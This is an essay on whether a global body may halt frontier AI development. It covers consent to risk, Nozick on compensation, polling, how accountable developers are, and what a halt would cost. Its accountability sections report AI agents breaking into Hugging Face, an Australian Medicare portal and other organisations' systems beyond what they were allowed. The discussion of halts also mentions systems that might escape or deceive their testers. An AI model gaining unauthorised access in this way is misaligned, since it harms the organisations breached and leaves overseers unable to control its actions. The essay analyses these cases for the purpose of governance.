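David Hume argued against Locke that a man carried aboard a ship asleep does not consent to the captain's authority by staying, since he could leave only by jumping into the sea. Silence or staying put is a sign of consent only if people could refuse without undue hardship and their refusal would make some difference. A chatbot user who closes her account remains as exposed to a catastrophe as before.

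The argument that people consent to the risk because their governments allow it has some force in the United States, where Congress could restrict the developers and voters can replace members of Congress. It has hardly any force in Kenya, because a government that cannot stop a company abroad has not given it permission by failing to stop it.

None of these substitutes shows that people outside the countries with frontier developers have accepted the risk. But imposing a risk without consent is not always wrong. Airlines, nuclear power stations and laboratories that handle dangerous viruses expose foreigners to some danger without asking them, and few people want to close them all. Critics of the companies therefore also need to explain which risks are too great to impose without consent.

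### Nozick on forbidding risky acts

The American philosopher Robert Nozick offers unexpected support for a global authority. He thought a state should do little more than protect people from violence, theft and fraud and enforce contracts. But in chapter 4 of *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), he considered when people may forbid someone else's risky act, and what they then owe the person they stop.

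Nozick first asks why people shouldn't be allowed to violate others' rights as long as they pay full compensation afterwards. One reason is that people would live in fear of some acts, such as assault, even if they knew they would be compensated. Another is that a buyer who needs the owner's consent must offer a share of the gains, while someone who takes first and pays later can keep them all. Some injuries, such as extinction, are also beyond compensation, so a rule that allowed harm only if the wrongdoer paid for it would in effect forbid them.

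Risk is harder because most risky acts harm nobody. If even a tiny chance of violating someone's rights were itself a violation, people could hardly drive a car. Nozick found it difficult to see how a natural-rights theory could draw a principled line between acceptable and unacceptable probabilities.

Häggström has the same difficulty. He would not object to a release with a 10⁻³⁰ chance of ending civilisation, since crossing a street may be more likely to set off a global catastrophe. A one-in-a-million chance of killing eight billion people means 8,000 expected deaths. He takes that number very seriously, but he will not call such a release forbidden on that basis alone, because philosophers still disagree about multiplying tiny probabilities by enormous harms. Amodei's estimate is far too high to raise this difficulty.

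Nozick thinks people who forbid a risky act to make themselves safer sometimes have to compensate the person they stop. He gives the example of a man with epilepsy who is forbidden to drive because he could have a seizure at the wheel, even though he might drive all his life without hurting anyone. The man can't do something important that almost everyone else may do. The people who are safer as a result should therefore make up for his disadvantage, for instance by covering the extra cost of taxis.

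Nozick argues that people who bar a dangerous driver from driving don't have to pay him whatever he would have charged to give up his car. He distinguishes an ordinary purchase from paying someone merely not to endanger you, which leaves you no better off than if that person had never existed. Without some limit like this on compensation, a developer could demand any price for not building a dangerous system, and other people would have a reason to threaten to build one.

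Nozick also limits the principle to activities that nearly everyone engages in and that matter in their lives. He wouldn't compensate someone forbidden to play Russian roulette on strangers, or a manufacturer made to give up an unusually dangerous process. A frontier developer looks a lot like that manufacturer. Almost nobody trains frontier models, so on this reading a global body could stop the largest training runs without compensating the developer.

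But Nozick saw that whether compensation is owed depends on how people classify the prohibited act. A developer's lawyers would describe its work as research and business, which are ordinary activities, while a halt body would describe it as training a system with more than 10²⁴ operations. The halt body's description identifies the danger, but the same method would unfairly deny compensation to the man with epilepsy, because very few people drive with a condition that causes seizures, even though nearly everyone drives.

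It may be more useful to compare what people can still do under each ban. A man banned from driving may be unable to get to work. Under MIRI's treaty, a developer could keep selling its existing systems, and most of its engineers could find other jobs. Its investors would lose profits they had hoped to make by endangering other people, and that loss is a weak basis for a claim.

The graduate student whose research the treaty would ban has a better claim to compensation, because research is a normal occupation. Compensation might mean paying her salary while she retrained. A hospital that lost its X-ray software under Buterin's pause would have an even stronger claim, because it was not doing anything dangerous and other people would be making themselves safer by taking away something it relied on.

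If the danger is real, a halt would make almost everyone safer, so the money for compensation should come from a wide group, perhaps through government contributions in proportion to national income. Under Nozick's principle, the halt body could not stop people if it refused to pay them the compensation they were owed.

Nozick's argument also explains why a body that could halt AI would not need a developer's consent. He holds that a group has only the rights that its members had as individuals and transferred to it. If a person may defend herself against someone who is about to endanger her life, she may let an organisation do it for her. But this would not give the organisation a right to forbid harmless work.

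### People who would gain from AI

The symmetry objection is that a halt would also affect eight billion people without asking them, and many of them would lose something. The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* reported an October 2026 poll by ABC News, the Washington Post and Ipsos in which 57 per cent of Americans said AI was bad for society, but 50 per cent said it was good for them personally. A cancer patient might die waiting for a drug that AI would have helped to find. If OpenAI needs her consent before exposing her to a risk of extinction, it seems that a halt body should need her consent before exposing her to a greater risk of dying of cancer.

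Consent cannot mean a veto here, because if everyone could veto both the development of advanced AI and a halt, both would be forbidden, although one of them has to happen. At most one side can have a veto, so people need some other reason for choosing what happens when they disagree.

The taxi example suggests a reason. Suppose one passenger is late for a job interview and tells the driver to jump, while his mother says to wait. The driver should wait. The son can accept a risk to his own life but not to hers. He may lose the job, but he was never entitled to endanger her to get to the interview. So stopping a dangerous act doesn't normally require the consent of everyone who would have gained from it.

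This also holds when the loss is much worse. If the taxi is carrying a kidney to a patient across the canal, the passengers may still refuse the jump, even though the patient might die and nobody has asked her.

The case changes if someone outside the taxi makes the decision. Suppose a police officer stops the car because she thinks the driver is about to jump the bridge. If she is right, she has protected the passengers, but if the bridge was level and safe to cross, she has blocked a rescue and the patient has a serious complaint against her. A body that could halt AI is in the officer's position. It would be protecting people from something developers had no right to do if the danger from AI is large, but if the danger is tiny, it would not have a good enough reason to stop companies from helping patients. The argument from consent cannot settle which situation we are in, because that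 depends on how large the danger is.

Even if the danger from AI is large, a halt might impose risks of its own. Buterin's pause would switch off systems that people already rely on, and enforcing MIRI's treaty could mean bombing a data centre. People living nearby have not agreed to that risk, just as the Kenyan nurse has not agreed to the risk from OpenAI. In these cases the symmetry objection is right, and the halt body needs as good a justification for the risk it imposes as a developer would.

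The comparison with the taxi also becomes weaker the longer a moratorium lasts. The taxi's passengers wait five minutes for the bridge to come down, but a long moratorium would be less like turning down a gamble and more like deciding how a generation should live. This is another reason to require states to reaffirm the treaty from time to time.

### What Americans have told pollsters

Pollsters have asked some people what they want, though mostly in the United States. Austin cites a 2026 Wall Street Journal poll in which 57 per cent of Americans favoured immediate federal regulation of AI, and 63 per cent favoured a pause in AI development and data centre construction so that safeguards could be put in place. Some of those who favoured a pause may mainly have wanted to keep a data centre out of their town. UA.News' *63% of US voters oppose AI data centers near homes* reports a CNBC poll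 in which 63 per cent of registered voters opposed having a data centre within ten miles of where they live.

Support for a pause also depends heavily on what other options people are offered. According to Verasight's *A temporary pause on more powerful AI systems has broad support*, 67 per cent of Americans favoured "a temporary pause on developing AI systems that can outperform humans at most tasks". Respondents were told that the pause would last until there were stronger regulations and that "some experts" had proposed it, which may have encouraged them to agree. Support for a pause was less than half as high in a Quinnipiac University poll that also let people choose a slower pace of development, reported in El Balad's *86% من الأمريكيين يؤيدون فرض معايير سلامة مستقلة على شركات الذكاء الاصطناعي*.

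| Poll | Date and sample | Choices | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verasight | 30 July to 4 August 2025; 1,509 US adults | Favour or oppose a temporary pause until there are stronger regulations | 67% favour, 16% oppose, 17% not sure |
| CNBC, in UA.News | 14 to 18 October 2026; 1,000 registered US voters | Pause until Congress adopts safety rules, or continue so as not to fall behind China | 52% pause, 32% continue |
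| Quinnipiac, in El Balad | Reported about 1 October 2026; Americans | Pause until safety can be assessed, slow down for the same purpose, keep the same pace, or speed up | 30% pause, 47% slow down, 14% same pace, 5% speed up |

CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* describes a similar pattern in a survey of 2,051 American adults on 16 to 18 September 2026. Most wanted AI development to slow down, and very few wanted it to stop completely. These results make it unlikely that the public would vote to end the whole enterprise, at least in the United States, contrary to the guess in Truthdig's essay that it probably would.

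The questions in the table are also about a pause, not a global body with the power to order one. Some of the 32 per cent who wanted to continue might change their minds if China had to stop too. But some people who would accept a pause from Congress might reject one from a Council in which China has a veto.

Polls about trust come closer to measuring perceived legitimacy, and they show low trust in both AI companies and the federal government. In the Quinnipiac poll, 74 per cent of Americans had little or no trust in the people who run AI companies. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *AI Topline*, a survey of 1,330 American adults in February and March 2026, found that 65 per cent thought the government had done "too little" to regulate AI, rather than "too much" or "about the right amount". But in a poll described in Fox News' *Blue-collar jobs among those least threatened by artificial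 intelligence*, 63 per cent of registered voters lacked faith in the federal government's ability to regulate AI properly. Many Americans seem to want more regulation from a government they doubt can regulate AI well.

The Pew Research Center's 2025 survey of 25 countries, *How People Around the World View AI*, found that people generally trusted the European Union most to regulate AI well, followed by the United States and then China. That is awkward for a Council whose first members would be the United States and China. But trusting a government to regulate AI is not the same as trusting a new international body or the UN, and people's answers might change once they had seen such a body at work.

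Even a very good poll would not amount to consent. If 67 per cent of a hospital's patients told a pollster they favoured an operation, the surgeon could not operate on the other third, and would still have to explain the operation to those who said yes and get their consent. Somebody who answers a survey doesn't take on a duty or give up a right, and may never have thought about the subject. Verasight's 1,509 respondents also had no authority to agree to anything on behalf of other Americans or people in other countries, such as Kenya.

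Polls can still be evidence against a claim that people have tacitly consented. In the poll in the Los Angeles Times, 64 per cent of Americans said AI was developing "too fast", which a developer would have to explain if it claimed that Americans had accepted the risk by using its products. A halt body that claimed to be carrying out the public's wishes would also have to explain why more of Quinnipiac's respondents wanted AI to slow down than wanted it to pause.

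## How accountable AI developers are in practice

People who never agreed to a risk may still be able to hold whoever imposes it to account. Families under a flight path are not asked for their consent, but a regulator can ground an unsafe aircraft and a court can make the airline pay if it crashes. Leaving the risk of AI to its developers would be easier to defend if the public had similar protection against them. Critics often say that developers are unaccountable. The comparative view relies on a milder version of that charge, which is that most of the people at risk have no say.

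Buchanan and Keohane divide accountability into three elements: standards that someone must meet, information that lets others judge whether the standards have been met, and sanctions they can impose if not. For example, a restaurant is accountable for its kitchen because it must follow a hygiene code, and an inspector can check the kitchen and close the restaurant if it breaks the code.

An institution can be highly accountable to the wrong people. The World Bank has long answered to its biggest donor countries, but that accountability does little for the people its rules affect. So it matters who holds an AI developer to account and for what.

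By this test, AI companies are accountable to the people who finance them. Investors want a return, see the accounts, and can withhold money or press the board to replace the chief executive. Rosenbacke and colleagues cite an estimate that Anthropic signed computing deals worth up to $517 billion in the eleven months to August 2026, many of them binding it for years. They think this money mostly rewards speed. Investors have some reason to want companies to be careful, since a scandal would cost them money. But human extinction would be no worse for shareholders than for anyone else, so owning shares gives them no extra reason to prevent it.

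### Promises that a company can change

In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its policy for managing catastrophic risks and dropped its pledge to pause if its safeguards were inadequate. There is a case for the change, since one company pausing alone may achieve little. But Anthropic had written the standard, judged its own performance against it and then removed it, and nobody outside the company could have made it keep the pledge.

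OpenAI did stop some of its work. It paused part of its training in August 2026, after its agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. It announced a wider pause in September and shelved the release of a model called GPT-6.1 Astra. Știrile ProTV's *Premierul Australiei vrea sancțiuni penale pentru companiile de IA care încalcă regulile* reports that OpenAI postponed a new model over safety concerns a few days after the public learned of another breach, in Australia.

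These costly decisions are evidence against the view that a company in a race will never hold back. Judging by the timing, bad publicity may have contributed, though OpenAI's managers may also have been frightened by what they found. Either way, OpenAI decided what to pause and for how long. Congress had given no agency the power to order a pause because a training run was too dangerous.

Outsiders also relied on the companies to detect that anything had gone wrong. Rosenbacke and colleagues report that OpenAI's engineers noticed some unauthorised activity in May but did not understand its wider significance until an audit in July. After OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach, Anthropic searched about 141,000 records of its own tests and found three cases, and later a fourth, in which its models had gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems.

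The embedded evaluators that Anthropic and OpenAI promised in September 2026 are meant to improve accountability. Nobody could have forced either company to make that promise. Gabriela Ramos, a former chief of staff at the OECD, asks how the companies will select evaluators who are supposed to be independent of them. Rosenbacke and colleagues write that outsiders at most laboratories can ask, warn or publish, but can't stop anything.

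What the evaluators achieve will depend largely on whom they may tell. Buchanan and Keohane point out that information supports accountability only if it reaches people who can use it and who want to. An evaluator who may report only to the chief executive informs someone who already has the power to stop. The same access would be far more useful if she could report directly to a regulator with the power to act. The companies could also withdraw access later unless a contract or law prevented it.

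### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) is a single page long. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) describes the four layers of control that the companies accepted:

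- controls to monitor models during training and use, covering cyberattacks and biological and chemical threats;
- an internal team to check that the controls work and to fix problems;
- outside auditors to test both;
- a committee of independent directors to review the audits and make sure that the company acts on them.

President Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it has no formal enforcement mechanism. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that on 3 December officials and the companies agreed that the companies would hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026 and have minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027. The companies also "will aim to" have a board committee meet to review compliance by 31 January.

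The accord covers all three elements of accountability, but keeps nearly all of that accountability inside the company. Each company sets its own standards, and its directors read the audits and decide what happens if something is wrong. Independent directors may well be braver than managers, and an auditor who resigned in protest would attract attention, but the directors could already have done all this without an accord. If a company misses the January date, the White House can embarrass it and perhaps put pressure on it in other ways, but the accord gives nobody a right to punish it.

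In June the president also ordered a voluntary scheme for the federal government to review some models before release. Ramos says it calls on developers to give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. Ramos doubts that officials could assess such systems so quickly without far more expertise.

### What the law can order

Governments can do more through legislation than through voluntary agreements. Four laws that bear on frontier developers show how far that power goes.

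| Law | From when | What officials can do | Can they stop a training run? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, rules for general-purpose models | Enforcement powers since 2 August 2026 | Demand documents, evaluate models, restrict or withdraw a model from the EU market, and fine up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | No express power to do so |
| California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act | 1 January 2026 | Seek up to $1 million per violation if a developer breaks its published safety framework or fails to report a serious incident | No |
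| New York's RAISE Act | 1 January 2027 | Seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones | No |
| US Federal Trade Commission Act | Long in force | Demand documents and testimony, and sue over unfair or deceptive practices | Only indirectly, by winning a case or a settlement |

A $1 million fine is about 13 minutes' revenue for a company that takes in $40 billion a year. The EU could fine the same company up to $1.2 billion, which is enough to get its directors' attention. Either fine could also do the company further damage if it gave customers or investors a reason to leave.

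Under California's law, a developer can face a penalty for breaking its own published framework, so some of its promises are enforceable. But the developer writes the framework and may change it, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons for the change. A developer could therefore lawfully drop a pledge to pause, though its staff and critics would be able to see that it had done so.

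The European Commission has the strongest power in the table, since it can take a model off a large and wealthy market. This power may influence decisions long before release, because a company planning an expensive training run would have to consider whether it could sell the result in Europe. But the Commission has much less power over a model that the developer keeps for its own use. This gap is serious because the incidents that alarmed governments in 2026 included breaches by models that companies had not yet released.

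#### The FTC investigation

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer-protection regulator, has pressed developers hardest for information. Curi (2026) reports in *Scoop* that the FTC sent OpenAI and Anthropic civil subpoenas of more than 50 pages each on 14 October 2026. It wants documents about security incidents and safeguards, as well as marketing material and privacy policies, and it plans to make senior executives testify. In terms of Buchanan and Keohane's three elements, the subpoenas require developers to give information to a body that can impose sanctions, which neither the evaluators nor the accord does.

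The FTC's standard is narrow, though. The agency can act against practices that are unfair or deceptive to consumers, and, according to The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic subpoenaed by FTC over AI safety incidents and consumer harms*, it has used that authority against companies that failed to secure their customers' data. In a 2021 settlement, the photo-app company Everalbum agreed to delete face-recognition models it had built with users' pictures. The FTC can therefore sometimes get a model deleted, but in that case it acted because of what the company had done to its customers. Consumer law is poorly suited to deciding whether a training run is too dangerous for the rest of the world.

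The standard may also discourage developers from making safety promises. If a developer advertises a safety practice and secretly abandons it, the FTC may be able to call that deception, but a developer that never promised anything would be harder to accuse. A regulator could still argue that such a developer's carelessness was unfair.

State governments are using similar laws. Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI on the day of the subpoenas, according to Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures*. Curi says the states accuse OpenAI of misleading users, including children, about the safety of its chatbot. If the states win, OpenAI may have to pay and change how it treats its users, but this would do less for people who have never used ChatGPT.

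Federal policy was still changing in the autumn. Curi reports that the Super Intelligence Force, a group of officials that Trump set up in October, announced that every AI company must immediately report and remedy incidents. The group is also considering how existing liability law might apply to AI. Andrew Ferguson, the FTC chairman, who helps to lead the group, has suggested that developers should pay for the harm if agents they instruct in cybersecurity tests hack someone. That would help victims after a breach, but it would not give any official the power to refuse the next training run.

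### The Medicare breach, date by date

One incident can show how the three elements work when a company's mistake harms people in another country. In June 2026, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending gained access to non-public files in a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses almost 100 pages of emails and text messages to reconstruct what followed. A minister tabled these documents in parliament in November after a senator asked for them.

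The agent got in on 19 June, Australian time. OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August, after reviewing a very large number of past test and training runs. On 1 September Sam Altman met Richard Marles, Australia's deputy prime minister, but they did not discuss the breach, according to Antena 3's *Culmea ironiei*.

On 10 September OpenAI emailed an inbox where Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, receives security tips from the public. Staff first saw the message the following afternoon. The prime minister's office learned of the breach nine days after the email arrived.

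By then about 92 days had passed since the agent got in. OpenAI did not record the breach in the first 54 days, as far as the documents show. It then knew for at least 29 days without telling the Australian government. The government delayed for the last nine days, so it bears some of the blame, but officials could not have acted on a breach they had no way of knowing about.

SBS News' *OpenAI apologises for AI models that breached Australian government websites* (2026) reports that OpenAI apologised in September and agreed to send its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, to a parliamentary committee. Kwon apologised again at the hearing in Sydney on 6 October. According to TVN24's *OpenAI przeprasza*, he said staff had treated the breach as a technical matter and wanted to deal with their technical counterparts, and he accepted that this was not good enough.

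OpenAI told Services Australia that it had found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records or personal information, and Prime Minister Anthony Albanese called the breach minor. OpenAI also found the breach through its own review and reported it without a legal order. Kwon told the committee that new safeguards had since let the company notify the government of New South Wales of another breach within 48 hours. If that is true, embarrassment and hard questions from parliament changed how the company behaved.

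Even so, the episode falls short on each element of accountability. It is unclear what legal standard OpenAI had failed to meet. ABC News' *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach* (2026) reports that nobody had established whether the breach broke Australian law, while HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* says it broke no current law. OpenAI decided when to share the information, and Computertrends' *Austrálie zpřísňuje dohled nad umělou inteligencí po průniku agenta OpenAI* notes that disclosing such incidents was entirely up to the companies.

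HeadTopics reports that the Australian Federal Police opened no investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime, and that OpenAI was not expected to face any consequences. An OpenAI executive did have to explain himself in public to elected representatives in Sydney, which has some value. But answering questions is only part of accountability, and the committee did not punish OpenAI or stop its training.

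#### What Australia plans to change

On 10 November Albanese accepted all 18 recommendations of a government review. He promised a safety regulator that would enforce standards on every frontier company operating in Australia, with financial penalties that the government had yet to set. Officials will also consider a new criminal offence. According to Știrile ProTV, it would apply to a company that failed to take reasonable steps to prevent harm caused by its AI model.

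The recommendations Australia accepted from its AI review are not yet law. EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) reports that the review recommended that officials consider a duty to report incidents but did not create one or set a start date. The government plans to introduce legislation in 2027.

A duty to report would fix the most obvious failing in the Medicare case, but the government would have to make hiding an incident more expensive than reporting it, because often only the company will know about it. Suppose a company expects to lose $5 million if it reports a breach and has a 10 per cent chance of being caught if it hides it. The penalty for hiding must then exceed $50 million, because a 10 per cent chance of paying $50 million costs $5 million on average. Reducing the penalty for companies that report promptly would also help, and HeadTopics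 reports that the Australian government expects to offer some protection of this kind.

Australia can make safety a condition of access to its market because it is rich enough that AI companies want to do business there. Many countries lack this advantage. If a poorer country passed the same law, a developer could stay away and lose only a few customers.

### What executives say about their own power

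The people who run these companies have openly acknowledged that they lack a mandate. Asked on *60 Minutes* in 2025, Amodei said that no one had elected him or Altman, and that he was deeply uncomfortable with a few companies and a few people making decisions about AI.

Amodei and Altman took a similar message to the UN Security Council on 23 September 2026. ABC News' *Tech leaders to UN* (2026) reports that both asked governments to set safeguards and ensure that no single company or country gained control of AI's power. Altman warned that "we could lose control of the future to AI". Amodei called for common testing standards and for agreement on how to check what a model can do.

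Britain's foreign secretary, Ed Miliband, said the two men were telling governments that preventing disaster "cannot be left to them", and he agreed with them. The American government disagreed. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the Council that worries about control were no reason to pause AI or constrain it with new global governance.

Critics of private control can fairly cite these statements as evidence. An executive who says his industry needs outside restraint is conceding that it has too little now, and he knows the industry better than most people. But the admission doesn't make him accountable, because he can keep the same power and a government can't be sure that his discomfort with it will last.

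Ramos suspects that Amodei's call to slow down could be partly self-serving, an attempt to get ahead of government regulation while public pressure was building. Amodei's warnings could also be sincere, and some of his proposals would cost Anthropic money. One test of sincerity is whether a company supports a sanction it could not later cancel. Supporting a law that let a regulator refuse its next training run would be much more convincing than inviting evaluators it has chosen, which is fairly easy to do. At the Australian hearings, both OpenAI and Anthropic said they would welcome a legal duty to report breaches by their agents, which falls somewhere in between.

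Even if every chief executive sincerely wanted a law to restrain the whole industry, the American government could refuse to pass one. The executives would then still decide how much risk everyone faced, while competing with one another.

### Who can punish a developer

Those who can penalize an AI developer for a bad decision are mostly its owners, employees and customers, and the governments of markets where it wants to do business.

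| Who | What they can do | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Investors and directors | Withhold money or replace executives | They may reward speed |
| Employees | Refuse work, resign or warn the public | The company can often replace them |
| Customers | Stop paying | They remain exposed to a catastrophe |
| Embedded evaluators | Inspect and warn | They can't order a stop |
| The FTC and US states | Investigate, sue and seek penalties | Mostly consumer harm and broken disclosure rules |
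| The US Congress | Pass a law that restricts or stops training | It has not done so |
| The European Commission | Fine a company or remove a model from the EU market | Little hold over models kept in-house |
| Australia | Question executives, and from 2027 perhaps fine companies | The regulator does not exist yet |
| A country with little market power | Ban a product at home | It can't reduce a danger that starts abroad |

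AI developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic are quite accountable for their finances and increasingly so for how they treat users, but hardly accountable for the decision to take a catastrophic risk. Each has to satisfy its investors, answer subpoenas in Washington and obey the European Commission if it wants to sell in Europe. But none of the four laws in the earlier table gives an official the job of deciding whether a training run is safe enough to begin.

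Like legal liability, other sanctions that come after the harm are a poor substitute for that decision when the harm could be catastrophic. OpenAI could apologise and improve its safeguards after the Medicare breach, but a catastrophe on the scale that Amodei fears might leave no parliament to hold the developer to account.

A defender of private development could reply that accountability is growing quickly. In 2026 alone, the Commission gained its power to fine, California's law took effect, and Australia announced a regulator. Anyone justifying a halt body that would last for decades should therefore compare it with the rules companies are likely to face by then, which may be stricter than today's. But the trend could reverse, since most of these powers depend on governments that want their own companies to lead in AI.

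Stricter national rules would still not give everyone a way to sanction AI developers. An American who dislikes what OpenAI is doing can write to her senator, and a German has some influence over the European Commission through the European Parliament. A Kenyan has neither option but can ask her own government to complain to OpenAI, which can choose whether to reply.

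## The risks and costs a halt body would impose

AI developers hardly have to answer to anyone for taking a catastrophic risk, but a halt body would do harm too. People would wait longer for any benefits of advanced AI. Officials might call a halt by mistake or never end it, and somebody might seize the power to halt AI and use it for other purposes.

### What people would lose by waiting

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, who introduced many people to the dangers of superintelligence, has also argued against a long delay in building it. In his working paper *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), he points out that about 170,000 people die every day of disease, ageing and other causes. He thinks a superintelligence with the right goals could cure diseases and reverse ageing. He therefore compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who is considering a risky operation, rather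 than to someone playing Russian roulette. The patient may die during the operation but will die before long without it.

His simplest model compares launching superintelligence now with never launching it. He assumes that the average person alive today would live about 40 more years without it. If people survive the launch, he assumes they would keep the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country and live about 1,400 more years on average. If *x* is the chance that the launch kills everyone, launching gives people an average of (1 − *x*) × 1,400 years, which is more than 40 as long as *x* is below about 97 per cent.

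The result depends heavily on the 1,400 years. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the average life, launching would be worthwhile only if the risk was below a third, because (1 − *x*) × 60 would have to exceed 40. The model also assumes that death rates fall as soon as the launch succeeds. Bostrom expects AI just short of superintelligence to reduce deaths slowly, because new treatments need long clinical trials and must then reach people around the world. A superintelligence might speed this up, but people would still have to make and deliver the treatments.

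A temporary halt affects when people build superintelligence, rather than whether they do. In Bostrom's timing model, safety research lowers the risk each year while people go on dying of other causes. With a starting risk of 20 per cent, his formula gives these results:

| How much the risk falls each year | Best delay |
|---|---|
| By 1% of its level | None |
| By 10% | About 8 months |
| By 50% | About 2½ years |
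| By 90% | About 1¼ years |

If the risk hardly falls during a delay, waiting adds too little safety to justify the deaths. If it falls very fast, a short delay is enough. A higher starting risk justifies a longer delay. If the risk starts at 50 per cent and falls by a tenth each year, the best delay is a little over nine years.

However, the formula overstates how many people would die during a short delay. To get an average of 40 remaining years, Bostrom gives everyone a constant 2.5 per cent chance of dying each year. But 170,000 deaths a day is only about 0.8 per cent of the world's population a year, because many people are young. At that rate, the best delay in the table's second row rises from 8 months to about 11 years. The true answer would be somewhat less than 11, because death rates among people alive today will rise as they age.

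Bostrom thinks a pause would be most useful late, once developers have a system capable of the final step but before they deploy it widely, because researchers could then study the actual system. His advice is "swift to harbor, slow to berth". MIRI wants development to stop much earlier, before AI can automate AI research. They disagree partly about whether developers could keep such a system under control while they studied it. Pausing at that stage would be too late if the system might escape or deceive its testers.

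Delay would also harm some people more than others. Bostrom argues that people who are old, sick or poor generally have the most reason to want an early launch, because they have less to lose and less time to wait. An 80-year-old with advanced cancer might not survive even a two-year halt. The argument is weaker for poor people, because it assumes new treatments would reach them. Bostrom leaves aside which countries would benefit most.

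A halt body could reduce these losses by allowing some uses of AI. MIRI's treaty would let existing systems keep running and could exempt medical technology. That would help a hospital that uses AI to read X-rays, but a specialised medical tool is unlikely to end ageing, the source of most of the benefit in Bostrom's model.

### Mistaken halts and halts that never end

In his February 2023 blog post *Should GPT exist?*, Scott Aaronson uses nuclear power as a warning. He writes that the activists who fought it in the 1970s and 1980s felt certain they were saving the world. In his view, they drove up its cost, made people more dependent on fossil fuels and so helped to cause climate change. Other things also made nuclear power expensive, but the activists could have done serious harm without noticing. A halt body could do the same if it blocked an AI system that would have helped to stop a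 pandemic.

Even with fairly good tests, most halts could be mistakes. If 1 in 50 planned systems were catastrophically dangerous, then 1,000 systems would include 20 dangerous ones. With a test that caught 90 per cent of the dangerous systems but wrongly flagged 10 per cent of the safe ones, the body would halt 18 dangerous systems and 98 safe ones. About 84 per cent of its halts would be mistakes.

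That might still be a good policy, just as it makes sense to keep a smoke alarm that usually goes off because of burnt toast. But people sometimes take the battery out of it. Bostrom warns that if a pause comes too early and seems pointless, people will be less willing to pause later when it matters.

A halt could also happen without anyone deciding to impose one. A cyberattack that kept one of Buterin's three bodies from signing could shut down industrial AI chips worldwide.

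Defenders of a halt body can reply that a mistaken halt, unlike extinction, is reversible. This is a good reason to accept some false alarms, but only if officials really would lift the halt.

Bostrom argues that a halt body could keep putting off a launch whenever the date came round, like someone who resolves to go swimming but balks at the cold water. This could happen even if everyone was rational. If the people in charge were always fairly young and healthy, each new group could have selfish reasons to wait a few more decades. Competition would normally prevent endless delay, because some company would go ahead, so Bostrom is more worried about "a coordinated international body with broad discretion over timing".

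Officials would also have a career incentive to keep a halt in place too long. An official who lifted a halt shortly before a catastrophe would be blamed for it, but if she kept it going a year too long, nobody could identify the patients who had died as a result.

A long halt can also make the restart more dangerous. If chips and algorithms keep improving while large training runs are illegal, developers may make a sudden leap once the halt ends. MIRI's proposed ban on research into better training methods would reduce this danger. But it would also make a mistaken halt harder to recover from, because many people who knew how to do the work would have moved to other fields.

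### If somebody captures the power to halt

Enforcing MIRI's treaty would take a lot of surveillance. Intelligence agencies and police would look for hidden chips by tracking supply chains and electricity use. Inspectors would demand access to suspicious sites, and the coalition would interview researchers to check that they were obeying the research ban. A government could use the same powers to watch its critics or steal industrial secrets. The Council could also exempt its members and keep the most powerful AI for itself.

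Aaronson points out that restricting a technology usually takes government force, and he cites the surveillance and mass imprisonment of the War on Drugs. Bostrom thinks the machinery for enforcing a global ban might eventually lead to "some sort of global totalitarian system".

Scher and colleagues at MIRI concede that their treaty creates "some pathways for authoritarian risk", but they think the current course is riskier. Governments or other groups could gain extreme power over everyone else by using advanced AI for mass surveillance, propaganda and police-state oppression. A halt would at least keep those tools from getting much better. MIRI's Barnett and Scher add that careful design and enforcement by several countries can reduce the risk of someone abusing the power to halt.

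Barnett and Scher's 2025 ratings give little support to the claim that a halt would carry less risk of "bad lock-in" than private development. Bad lock-in means a harmful state of affairs that lasts, such as a stable global dictatorship. Of the four possible futures they rated, a halt and private development under light regulation both got "Mid" for this risk, and only a race by the US government to dominate AI got "High". The ratings are rough, and two futures rated "Mid" may not be equally dangerous. Barnett and Scher did rate a halt as safer than private development for war, misuse and loss of control over AI.

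The reasons they give also have problems. MIRI's treaty would let governments keep using existing AI, including any surveillance tools they already have. Enforcement by several countries is a weak safeguard if two of them control the Council. American and Chinese officials might watch each other's training runs closely for fear of being cheated, but they would have much less reason to protect a Brazilian scientist from the Council or a Chinese dissident from her own government.

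Bostrom's comparison of pauses partly supports MIRI. If one government imposes a moratorium, it may exempt national security work, which would move AI into the military and make it easier for a leader to seize power. A global ban with effective inspections and no exemptions might avoid this. A halt body is therefore probably less of a threat to freedom than one government racing to control superintelligence. It is much harder to say whether a halt body would be less of a threat than private companies under strict national laws.

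### Counting the lives on each side

With about 8 billion people alive, one percentage point of extinction risk equals 80 million expected deaths. Bostrom's figure of 170,000 deaths a day comes to about 62 million a year. Even if AI would end all death as soon as it arrived, a halt that removed one percentage point of risk would prevent more expected deaths than it allowed if it delayed AI by less than about 1.3 years (80 ÷ 62).

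AI would almost certainly prevent fewer deaths than that. The table shows the longest delay for which a halt would at least break even.

| Extinction risk the halt removes | If AI would prevent all deaths | If AI would prevent half | If AI would prevent a tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 percentage points | 7 weeks | 3 months | 1.3 years |
| 1 percentage point | 1.3 years | 2.6 years | 13 years |
| 5 percentage points | 6.5 years | 13 years | 65 years |

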